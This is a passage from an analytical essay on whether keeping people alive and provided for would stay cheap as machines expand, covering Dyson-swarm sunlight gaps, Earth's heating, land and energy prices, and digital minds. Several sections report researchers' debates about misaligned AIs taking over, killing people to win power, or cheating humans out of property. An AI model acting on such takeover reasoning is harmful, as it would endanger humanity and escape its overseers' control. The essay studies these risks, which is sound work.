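The gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. The builders could instead leave a permanently empty band all the way round, which would take up

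band = Earth's radius / Earth's distance from the Sun = 4.3 × 10^-5

or nearly 100,000 times as much of the sphere.

But the real Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, and the Earth receives light from its whole face. The gap in the first formula would be only 4,900 kilometres wide and would let through one part in 30,000 of the sunlight that usually reaches the Earth. The gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide to keep the Sun's whole face in view from the Earth.

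| Share of the sphere left open | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real size |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| Permanently empty band | 4.3 × 10^-5 | 0.7% |

Most of the light escaping through the wider gap would miss the Earth, but a small second layer of collectors beyond the planet could catch it. The figure Yudkowsky uses, 4.5 × 10^-10, is therefore a lower limit that the builders could approach only with extra equipment.

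Freely orbiting collectors could not leave an empty band around the plane of the Earth's orbit. Every orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so each collector crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice each time it circles the Sun. A very light sail could stay out of the band if the pressure of sunlight held it up against the Sun's gravity, but even iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would be about five times too heavy.

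Collectors could instead turn edge-on whenever they came between the Earth and the Sun, since a thin film blocks almost no light from the side. A collector orbiting in the same plane as the Earth would have to turn aside for six and a half hours every 116 days and would lose 0.2% of its output. One on a steeply tilted orbit would usually cross that plane while the Earth was elsewhere, so it would have to turn only about twice a century. The whole swarm would lose 1.4 × 10^-5 of its output, the same as with the moving gap.

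This would work only if the swarm's owners maintained the collectors for as long as the swarm existed. If 1% of the collectors failed to turn, the Earth would lose about 1% of its sunlight and cool by almost 2 degrees.

### Too cold or too hot

Nate Soares of MIRI writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that life on Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. Whether it would freeze depends on where the swarm's heat goes, since collectors have to radiate it away as infrared. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) works this out for complete spheres around small stars. A sphere gives off as much energy as its star does, so its temperature in kelvins is

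T = [L / (4π × R² × σ)]^(1/4)

where L is the star's output, R is the radius of the sphere and σ is the same constant as in the Earth's heat balance. A sphere four times as wide is half as hot. The next table applies this to the Sun and adds the infrared that would reach the Earth, averaged over its surface. For comparison, the Earth now absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre.

| Radius of the sphere (Earth's distance = 1) | Temperature of the sphere | Infrared reaching the Earth (watts per square metre) |
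|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 360°C | 340 |
| Just over 1 | 120°C | 1,360 |
| 2.13 | −3°C | 300 |
| 10 | −149°C | 14 |
| 30 (Neptune) | −201°C | 1.5 |

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would therefore leave the Earth dark but not necessarily cold, because the infrared would carry as much energy as the lost sunlight. The Earth would freeze only if the machines sent most of the heat or power in other directions. If they left a gap for sunlight without redirecting the heat, the Earth would absorb twice as much energy, which would raise its average temperature to about 70°C even without feedbacks.

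The builders might solve this with a sheet between the Earth and the Sun that let visible light through and reflected infrared, as coatings on modern windows do. Nobody has designed or tested such a sheet, but even one with ten times the area of the Earth's disc would have only 3 × 10^-8 of the area of the collectors. That fraction is larger than the 4.5 × 10^-10 for the light itself, but still tiny.

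Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effects of enclosing the Sun in a sphere of solar cells. A sphere outside the Earth's orbit would not block the planet's sunlight, but it would radiate heat toward the planet. A complete one would warm the Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Small spheres inside the orbit would either overheat their own cells or take too much of the Earth's light. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the cells would be about 400 kelvins, which would limit their efficiency to 25%, pv magazine reports.

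As a compromise, Peters suggests a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with solar cells covering 22% of its surface. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, over a billion times the power of Shulman's 10,000-terawatt economy, and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. But building it would take silicon with about 40% of Mercury's mass.

If stopping at 22% were the only way to keep the Earth cool, the builders would have to give up more than three-quarters of the power available to them. There are probably ways to give up less. A complete sphere at Neptune's distance would warm the Earth by only about a degree, though it would need a much larger area of collectors. The claim that sparing the Earth uses less than a billionth of the Sun's output therefore assumes that the builders can also keep it cool without giving up much.

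### The cost of delay

Industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable long before anyone finished a Dyson swarm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate is more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Machines could prevent this by expanding their industry more slowly or moving it into space sooner, but either would delay them.

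Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks even preserving the Earth would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources that machines could eventually reach. Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Neither of them shows a calculation, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort.

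The month looks optimistic. Suppose that protecting the Earth forces the machines to begin their expansion into space with less industry, and that they then grow at the same rate as they would have otherwise. The delay is

delay = doubling time × log2(industry without protection / industry with protection)

If the economy doubles every year, a month's delay is equivalent to starting with 6% less industry. Protecting the Earth could delay the machines' growth in space by much longer. Limiting warming to one degree instead of 12 would cut the heat that machines could release on Earth about twelvefold. If their industry in space therefore started at a twelfth of the size, it would be 3.6 doublings, or 3.6 years, behind. The delay would be under a month only if the economy doubled about every eight days or faster. Machines might avoid much of the delay by launching a small seed factory early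 and letting it grow in space.

Greenblatt's estimate of the long-run loss is more reliable. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a month of its light is about 1.7 × 10^-11 of what remains, and ten years is 2 × 10^-9. The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies out of reach, but over billions of years, so a short delay loses a similarly small fraction of them. The estimate of the loss would therefore still be nearly right even if the delay could be fifty times longer or shorter than Greenblatt assumes.

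The one-billionth estimate applies only to machines that care about the very distant future as much as the near one. Greenblatt acknowledges that impatient machines might refuse to wait. If they valued each year 1% less than the year before, a month's delay would lose them almost 0.1% of everything they wanted, nearly a million times his estimate.

Competition could make delay matter even more. Saving a few days would gain machines as a whole almost nothing, but it could decide which of two rival groups wins. If both groups double their industry every year and one pauses for a month, it falls 6% behind and stays 6% behind. If they double every 16 days, the same pause leaves it with about a quarter of its rival's industry. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

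Keeping the Earth habitable requires giving up the largest share of power while the Earth is the only place to build, so that is when people most need protection. At that stage, limiting warming to one degree instead of 12 would reduce the power available to the machines by more than nine-tenths. Once they had 10^19 watts in space, leaving the Earth all its sunlight would mean forgoing less than 2% as much power as they already had.

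### Whether anyone would pay

Even if keeping the Earth habitable takes only a tiny share of the Sun's light, whoever controls that light must be willing to give it up. Yudkowsky imagines a billionaire being asked for $77. The billionaire could make about two billion such gifts before running out of money, but there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. Similarly, a machine that cares nothing for people would have no reason to choose the Earth over everything else it could do with the light.

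Yudkowsky thinks companies would replace an AI that stopped short of using all the sunlight with a more ambitious one, because the ambitious one would make more money. Even an AI that minimized its own effort might build successors to do the work for it, and those successors might not share its limits. His argument holds if just one powerful system always finds a use for more energy and the others don't stop it.

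Christiano accepts that AI would be dangerous if it were completely indifferent to human survival, but he doubts it would be. He estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of the available resources by killing everyone, so even a very slight preference for human survival could outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that to protect nature or spare strangers. He doubts anyone could be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilisation that made it.

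Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values. He also thinks an AI that cared a little about something like humans might replace them with an improved version. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which would give the first a reason to get rid of them. Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, answers that several superintelligent police for each person would use little energy compared with human bodies.

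Much of this disagreement is about what it means to care slightly. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. A machine with a mild liking for the Earth might always prefer another galaxy, just as someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches instead of spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that he means machines that would actually give up a billionth of their resources, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

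Whether machines would keep the Earth habitable seems to depend mainly on what they value, so the size of the loss can't settle the question. Machines that compare the Earth with what else they could build will consider a galaxy a large loss, while machines that respect existing lives may hardly consider the loss. Training might produce either kind. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that machines would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small one would not be enough. He still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, partly because killing people might help the machines win power.

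If machines have only a slight concern for people, it may also protect less than people hope. Greenblatt notes that such machines might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. The Earth's sunlight is safe only if the machines also care about what people want.

Enforced rights could make people less dependent on goodwill. In the comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one critic argues that taking people's resources by force would mean fighting them, breaking laws and making other AIs distrust the aggressor, for very little gain. Another doubts that property rights can work between parties with such unequal abilities, since people could no more check a deal with a superintelligence than a dog could check one with its owner. A superintelligence could therefore cheat people out of everything they owned without using force.

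A commenter on *On eating the sun* expects that, if people remain in charge, any roughly democratic system would leave the Sun alone, because most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies. But such a system could also allow a Dyson swarm that left the Earth its sunlight and kept it cool.

A right to sunlight would be easy to monitor but harder to enforce. Satellites already measure the Sun's light to within about a tenth of a percent, so people would notice a swarm of collectors dimming it long before the Earth had cooled much. To stop the dimming, they would need control over the collectors, or allies strong enough to make the owners turn them aside.

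## Why a small physical share can be expensive

Even if nobody takes land or sunlight from people by force, richer buyers can outbid them. The price of a hectare or a kilowatt-hour depends on what other buyers would pay, so people who use only a billionth of an economy's energy could still spend most of their income on that energy.

In podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *China is killing the US on energy*, Casey Handmer, founder of the solar-fuel company Terraform Industries, says AI companies care whether power is available but hardly care what it costs. He roughly estimates that 10 cents of a customer's $100 AI bill goes to electricity. If power cost a hundred times as much, the company could cover the increase by raising the bill to $110.

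Households could not afford electricity at $3 a kilowatt-hour. If electricity supplied all the energy, a year of the basic budget would cost about $13,000 at that price and a year of the rich-world budget about $263,000, compared with $130 and $2,600 at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour. The bills would be this high however small a share of the world's energy the budgets took.

### What a hectare could earn

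Suppose a solar farm supplies 20 watts per square metre, the more optimistic of the two earlier figures. A hectare is 10,000 square metres, so

electricity per year = 20 × 10,000 watts × 8,760 hours = 1.75 gigawatt-hours

At 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, this electricity would sell for about $52,600. American cropland rents for an average of $395 a hectare ($160 an acre), according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026), so the electricity would bring in 133 times the average rent.

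A solar company would not offer 133 times the rent, because it also has to pay for the panels:

most it would pay for the land = sales of electricity − yearly cost of the panels

Handmer says the usual quote for solar power is $1 million a megawatt, including installation. Panels in Texas average about a quarter of their peak output, so a hectare that supplies 200 kilowatts needs 800 kilowatts of panels, which cost $800,000. Repaying that over 30 years at 5% interest takes about $52,000 a year. About $500 a year is left for the landowner, and maintenance would use that up.

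Cheaper panels would change the result a great deal:

| Installed cost per watt | Yearly cost of panels per hectare | Surplus if power sells at 3 cents | Power price at which the surplus equals farm rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $52,000 | $500 | 3.0 cents |
| $0.50 | $26,000 | $26,500 | 1.5 cents |
| $0.10 | $5,200 | $47,400 | 0.3 cents |

Handmer thinks the total cost could fall much further, since the panels alone would cost 8 cents a watt without tariffs. A commenter on Splitting Infinity who works in solar finance says his prices are far too low for American projects and reports a recent quote of 30 cents.

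Landowners would keep the large surpluses in the third column only if land were scarce. While farmland rents for $395 a hectare, companies can cover more of it with solar panels, and competition will push the price of power down towards the figures in the last column. Electricity buyers then get the benefit of cheaper panels. Land becomes expensive when the good sites are full and demand keeps rising, because nobody can undercut the existing solar farms by building on another field.

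### What data centres pay for land

Data centre developers can pay more for land than solar farm developers can because the chips cost so much. Patel guesses that the chips for a 5-gigawatt site would cost $250 billion, and Handmer reckons that powering it with solar panels would take 50,000 acres. *Texas Land Market Hits New Milestones as Prices Continue to Rise* (Estes, 2026) puts the average price of rural land in Texas at $5,214 an acre in 2025. At that price the land would cost $260 million, or 0.1% as much as the chips. A developer who spent an extra 1% of the chip budget on land could pay another $50,000 an acre.

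Developers have recently offered between about $43,000 and several million dollars an acre:

| Land | Price per acre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average American cropland, 2026 | $6,020 | – |
| Half of a 1,200-acre farm in Kentucky | Over $43,000 | Owners refused |
| 261 acres in Pennsylvania | $60,000 | Owner refused |
| Other farms | Over $120,000 | Owners refused |
| Nearly 200 acres in Prince William County, Virginia | $3.5 million | Amazon bought it |
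| Under 100 acres elsewhere in northern Virginia | Over $6 million | An investor bought it |

*Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports the Pennsylvania offer, and *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (Farm Policy News, 2026) reports the highest offers that farmers refused. *Virginia farm worth $2M listed at $50M* (FOX 5) gives the size of Amazon's purchase and reports that data centres are outbidding home builders.

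The Pennsylvania farmer instead accepted $1.9 million from a preservation programme that bars building on his land, according to BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers*, which also reports the Kentucky offer. He can still sell the farm to another farmer, but he probably gave up more than $10 million to keep it as farmland.

These prices are for unusual sites that have plenty of electricity and water and permission to build. Jacobs's *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land* reports a projection that new data centres will need about 40,000 acres of such land worldwide over five years. That is about 160 square kilometres, or three-millionths of the world's farmland. Meanwhile, the average rent for American cropland fell by a dollar an acre this year.

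Solar farms have also had only a local effect on land prices so far. A study of 40 states found that farmland within two miles of a large solar farm rose in price by an average of 19.4%, but the effect disappeared within six years (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). AI has made land very expensive in a few well-connected places, but it has not yet made ordinary land scarce.

### How much income goes to natural resources

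Owners of natural resources (fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture) receive less than 5% of the world's income, according to *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024). The share has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled in that time.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Patel, cites this figure and says the share could stay low for a long time after machines take over all work. But the share would presumably rise to 100%, it adds, if solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

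Trammell and Patel do not derive that number, but the reasoning is probably that robots can build more robots, while the supply of land is fixed. Competition pushes a robot's earnings down towards the cost of replacing it. Once every site is full, anyone who wants to run another machine has to outbid someone for a site, so the landowner collects the difference between the value of what the machine produces and what its owner keeps. Land's share would still be somewhat below 100%, because machines wear out and their owners would probably want some interest.

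Eden and Kuruc do not expect the resource share to grow substantially. Their forecast assumes that the human population will stay close to the sizes it has had before, so it does not cover an economy that adds trillions of machine workers. What happens in that case depends on how easily machinery and labour can replace natural resources. If the supply of natural resources stays fixed and the share starts at 5%, the standard formula is

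share / (1 − share) = (5 / 95) × (growth of everything else)^((1 − s) / s)

where s is the elasticity of substitution. The results differ enormously:

| Growth of everything else | Resource share if s = 0.5 | If s = 1 | If s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 34% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 100-fold | 84% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000-fold | 98% | 5% | 0.2% |

A share that stayed steady for fifty years suggests an elasticity near 1, or a lower one offset by better technology. Either way, we can infer little from it about a planet where nearly all the good sites are in use. The elasticity would probably fall as the last of them filled up, because farmers can replace land with fertiliser only up to a point and no machine runs without energy.

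### People with land and people without

Trammell and Patel note that $411,000, the price of a median American house, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Solar panels on that land could supply 32 megawatts at 20 watts per square metre, enough for 32 people on the lavish budget, but they would cost about $130 million. The land is cheap today because there is far more of it than anyone can afford to cover with panels.

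If solar panels became cheap and land scarce, a family that owned pasture would be rich, but one that owned only a house might not be. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth.

Landowners may not benefit either, because they may sell before the price rises. The northern Virginia plot that sold for $615 million had cost $57 million four years earlier. Jacobs reports that a developer in Georgia paid $4 million for land and sold it to Amazon for $270 million a year later.

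Higher land values can hurt owners who want to keep farming. A farmer quoted by Ambrook complains that data centres' offers raise the value of nearby land, and therefore her neighbours' taxes. If a hectare were worth $500,000, a 1% property tax would be $5,000 a year, nearly 13 times what the land now earns as cropland.

People with neither land nor shares would depend on wages or on other people's generosity. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all work and computing power grows without limit. Nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. Wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AI, but they stop growing while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

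Restrepo's result depends on computing staying plentiful enough to make everything else cheap. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what happens if natural resources run short instead. Machine workers could then multiply until wages barely covered their running costs, and a human might not be able to live on that wage.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose energy is so scarce that an hour of work earns only the electricity a machine would use to do the same work. Someone competing with a one-kilowatt machine for eight hours a day would earn 8 kilowatt-hours, which averages 333 watts over the whole day and is less than the basic budget. Someone competing with a 20-watt machine would average less than 7 watts, while a human body alone needs about 100. The worker could charge more if chips were also expensive, but better machines would keep lowering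 the most the worker could charge.

A tax on natural resources could share the gains. Trammell and Patel point out that taxing land doesn't slow growth or drive the land abroad, though it can't raise more than the land earns. But if an economy grew a hundredfold, dividing just 5% of its income equally would give everyone five times today's average income. That payment would buy much less land and energy than it would today if their prices had risen as fast as the economy.

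### Things nobody can make more of

Some goods would stay scarce even with unlimited energy. Trammell and Patel suggest that quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Suppose a bay has room for 1,000 houses and the people who live there spend a tenth of their income on them. Then

yearly price of a house = (0.1 × total income of the residents) / 1,000

If everyone's income rises a thousandfold, so does the price of a house by the bay, and the same people go on living there. The price can rise further if food, cars and nursing come to cost almost nothing, because people then have more money left to bid for things factories can't make. Someone whose income rose only tenfold while everyone else's rose a thousandfold would be much richer in most ways but would be outbid for the house.

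Competition for the bay would mostly be between people, including those who own the machines. Machines might add no demand for it at all, since a view doesn't increase a solar farm's income.

Attention from other people is also limited. If 10 billion people are each awake for 16 hours a day, they have 160 billion hours of attention to give each day, and robots can't add to it. Status is scarcer still, because one person can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Shulman and Bostrom describe the pleasure people take in status and power as "structurally scarce".

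People who own no beaches or other property still have their attention to sell, and if rich people insisted on human teachers, nurses and singers, they would have to pay for it. Restrepo doubts this would keep wages growing. He thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, which would limit what people could charge for it. As an example, he asks whether anyone would refuse the best medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. His argument seems more convincing for medicine than for friendship, where many people want the attention of a particular person.

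### Minds that gain more from less

People could have to compete for resources with digital minds as well as with richer buyers. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that some digital minds might have a stronger moral claim to those resources than people do. They call a mind a super-beneficiary if it gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources.

If each digital mind ran on 20 watts, the power in one person's basic budget would support 25 of them. A digital mind needs no housing, food or medicine, and the virtual goods it might want are cheap. Its designers could give it stronger pleasures than people can feel, or wishes that are easy to satisfy. It could also copy itself within minutes.

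Simple utilitarianism, which aims only for the greatest total wellbeing, would then give everything to the digital minds and let humanity die out if it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this, and many people reject the theory. But they show that ordinary ideas of fairness could also harm humans. Suppose everyone, human or digital, received an equal share of Shulman's 10,000 terawatts. Once there were 500 trillion digital minds, each share would be 20 watts, which is enough for a digital mind but too little to keep a human from starving.

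Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to digital super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By utilitarian standards, the third division is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary people may also find it more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because the economy would be so large.

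Whether 0.01% is generous depends on the size of the economy:

| Power supply | 0.01% of it, for each of 10 billion people |
|---|---|
| Shulman's 10,000 terawatts | 100 watts |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 kilowatts |
| 10^19 watts | 100 kilowatts |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 terawatts |

In Shulman's Earth-bound economy, this division would give people a fifth of the basic budget. To give them the rich-world budget, the economy would have to use a million terawatts, nearly six times the sunlight the Earth receives. The division therefore works well only after most of the economy has moved into space. Until then, people would need a much larger share.

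Shulman and Bostrom think such an agreement would be harder to keep than to describe, because digital minds could soon outnumber and outvote people. They suggest limiting copying, or creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold people's rights. They compare supporting humans to supporting other minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But they worry about designing minds to consent to an unequal arrangement, and ask whether favouring humans would resemble racial supremacy.

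This assumes that digital minds can have wellbeing, or at least interests that matter, which nobody has established. If they can't, their efficiency gives them no moral claim on people's resources, though their owners could still outbid people.

### When people stay cheap to provide for

The best reason to think that providing for people would stay cheap is that machines can be put almost anywhere. Handmer imagines solar-powered data centres in uninhabited parts of Texas, linked to the rest of the world by a cable. Trammell and Patel expect robot factories to spread to empty regions, international waters and space, because the factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers.

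People can also live where machines would earn little. Poor land is already much cheaper than good land. Nebraska pasture rents for $29.50 an acre and cropland for $227, according to CropWatch's *Nebraska 2026 Farm Real Estate Value and Cash Rent* (2026). Cloudy land would also be cheap, because solar companies would leave it to farmers until power became much more expensive. With panels at 50 cents a watt and power at 1.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, a solar farm with half the sunlight would lose about $13,000 per hectare a year.

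If land rent rose to $26,500 a hectare, the land to grow one person's plant-based diet would cost about $3,700 a year, compared with $55 now. The electricity to make the same food in a factory would cost $160 to $390 a year at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, so people would probably switch to factory-made food, which would limit the harm from high rents.

Solar power in orbit would also limit land prices, at least for computing. Google estimates that if launch costs fell to $200 per kilogram, putting solar satellites in orbit would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt, or 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. Data-centre owners would not pay much more than that for power on the ground. If panels cost 3 cents for each kilowatt-hour they produced, land could rent for at most about $110,000 a hectare. This is 280 times today's rent, but the basic budget would still cost only about $400 a year, and the rich-world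 budget about $8,000. Many people could afford that, though the world's poorest could not without help.

The ceiling holds only if companies can launch satellites as fast as demand grows, and it does little to limit what factories on Earth would pay. If machines' energy use doubled every year and satellites became available three years late, demand would reach eight times what sites on Earth could supply. A limit on waste heat could make energy scarce sooner, since releasing only about 670 terawatts would warm the Earth by one degree. Permits to release heat would then earn much of the money that land otherwise would.

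Providing for people stays cheap as long as machines can keep expanding onto new sites at little extra cost. Prices rise if that expansion outruns the supply of sites, or if people want the same places as richer buyers. People who own enough land or hold heat permits could still gain from the shortage, but people with neither would need a share of someone else's income.
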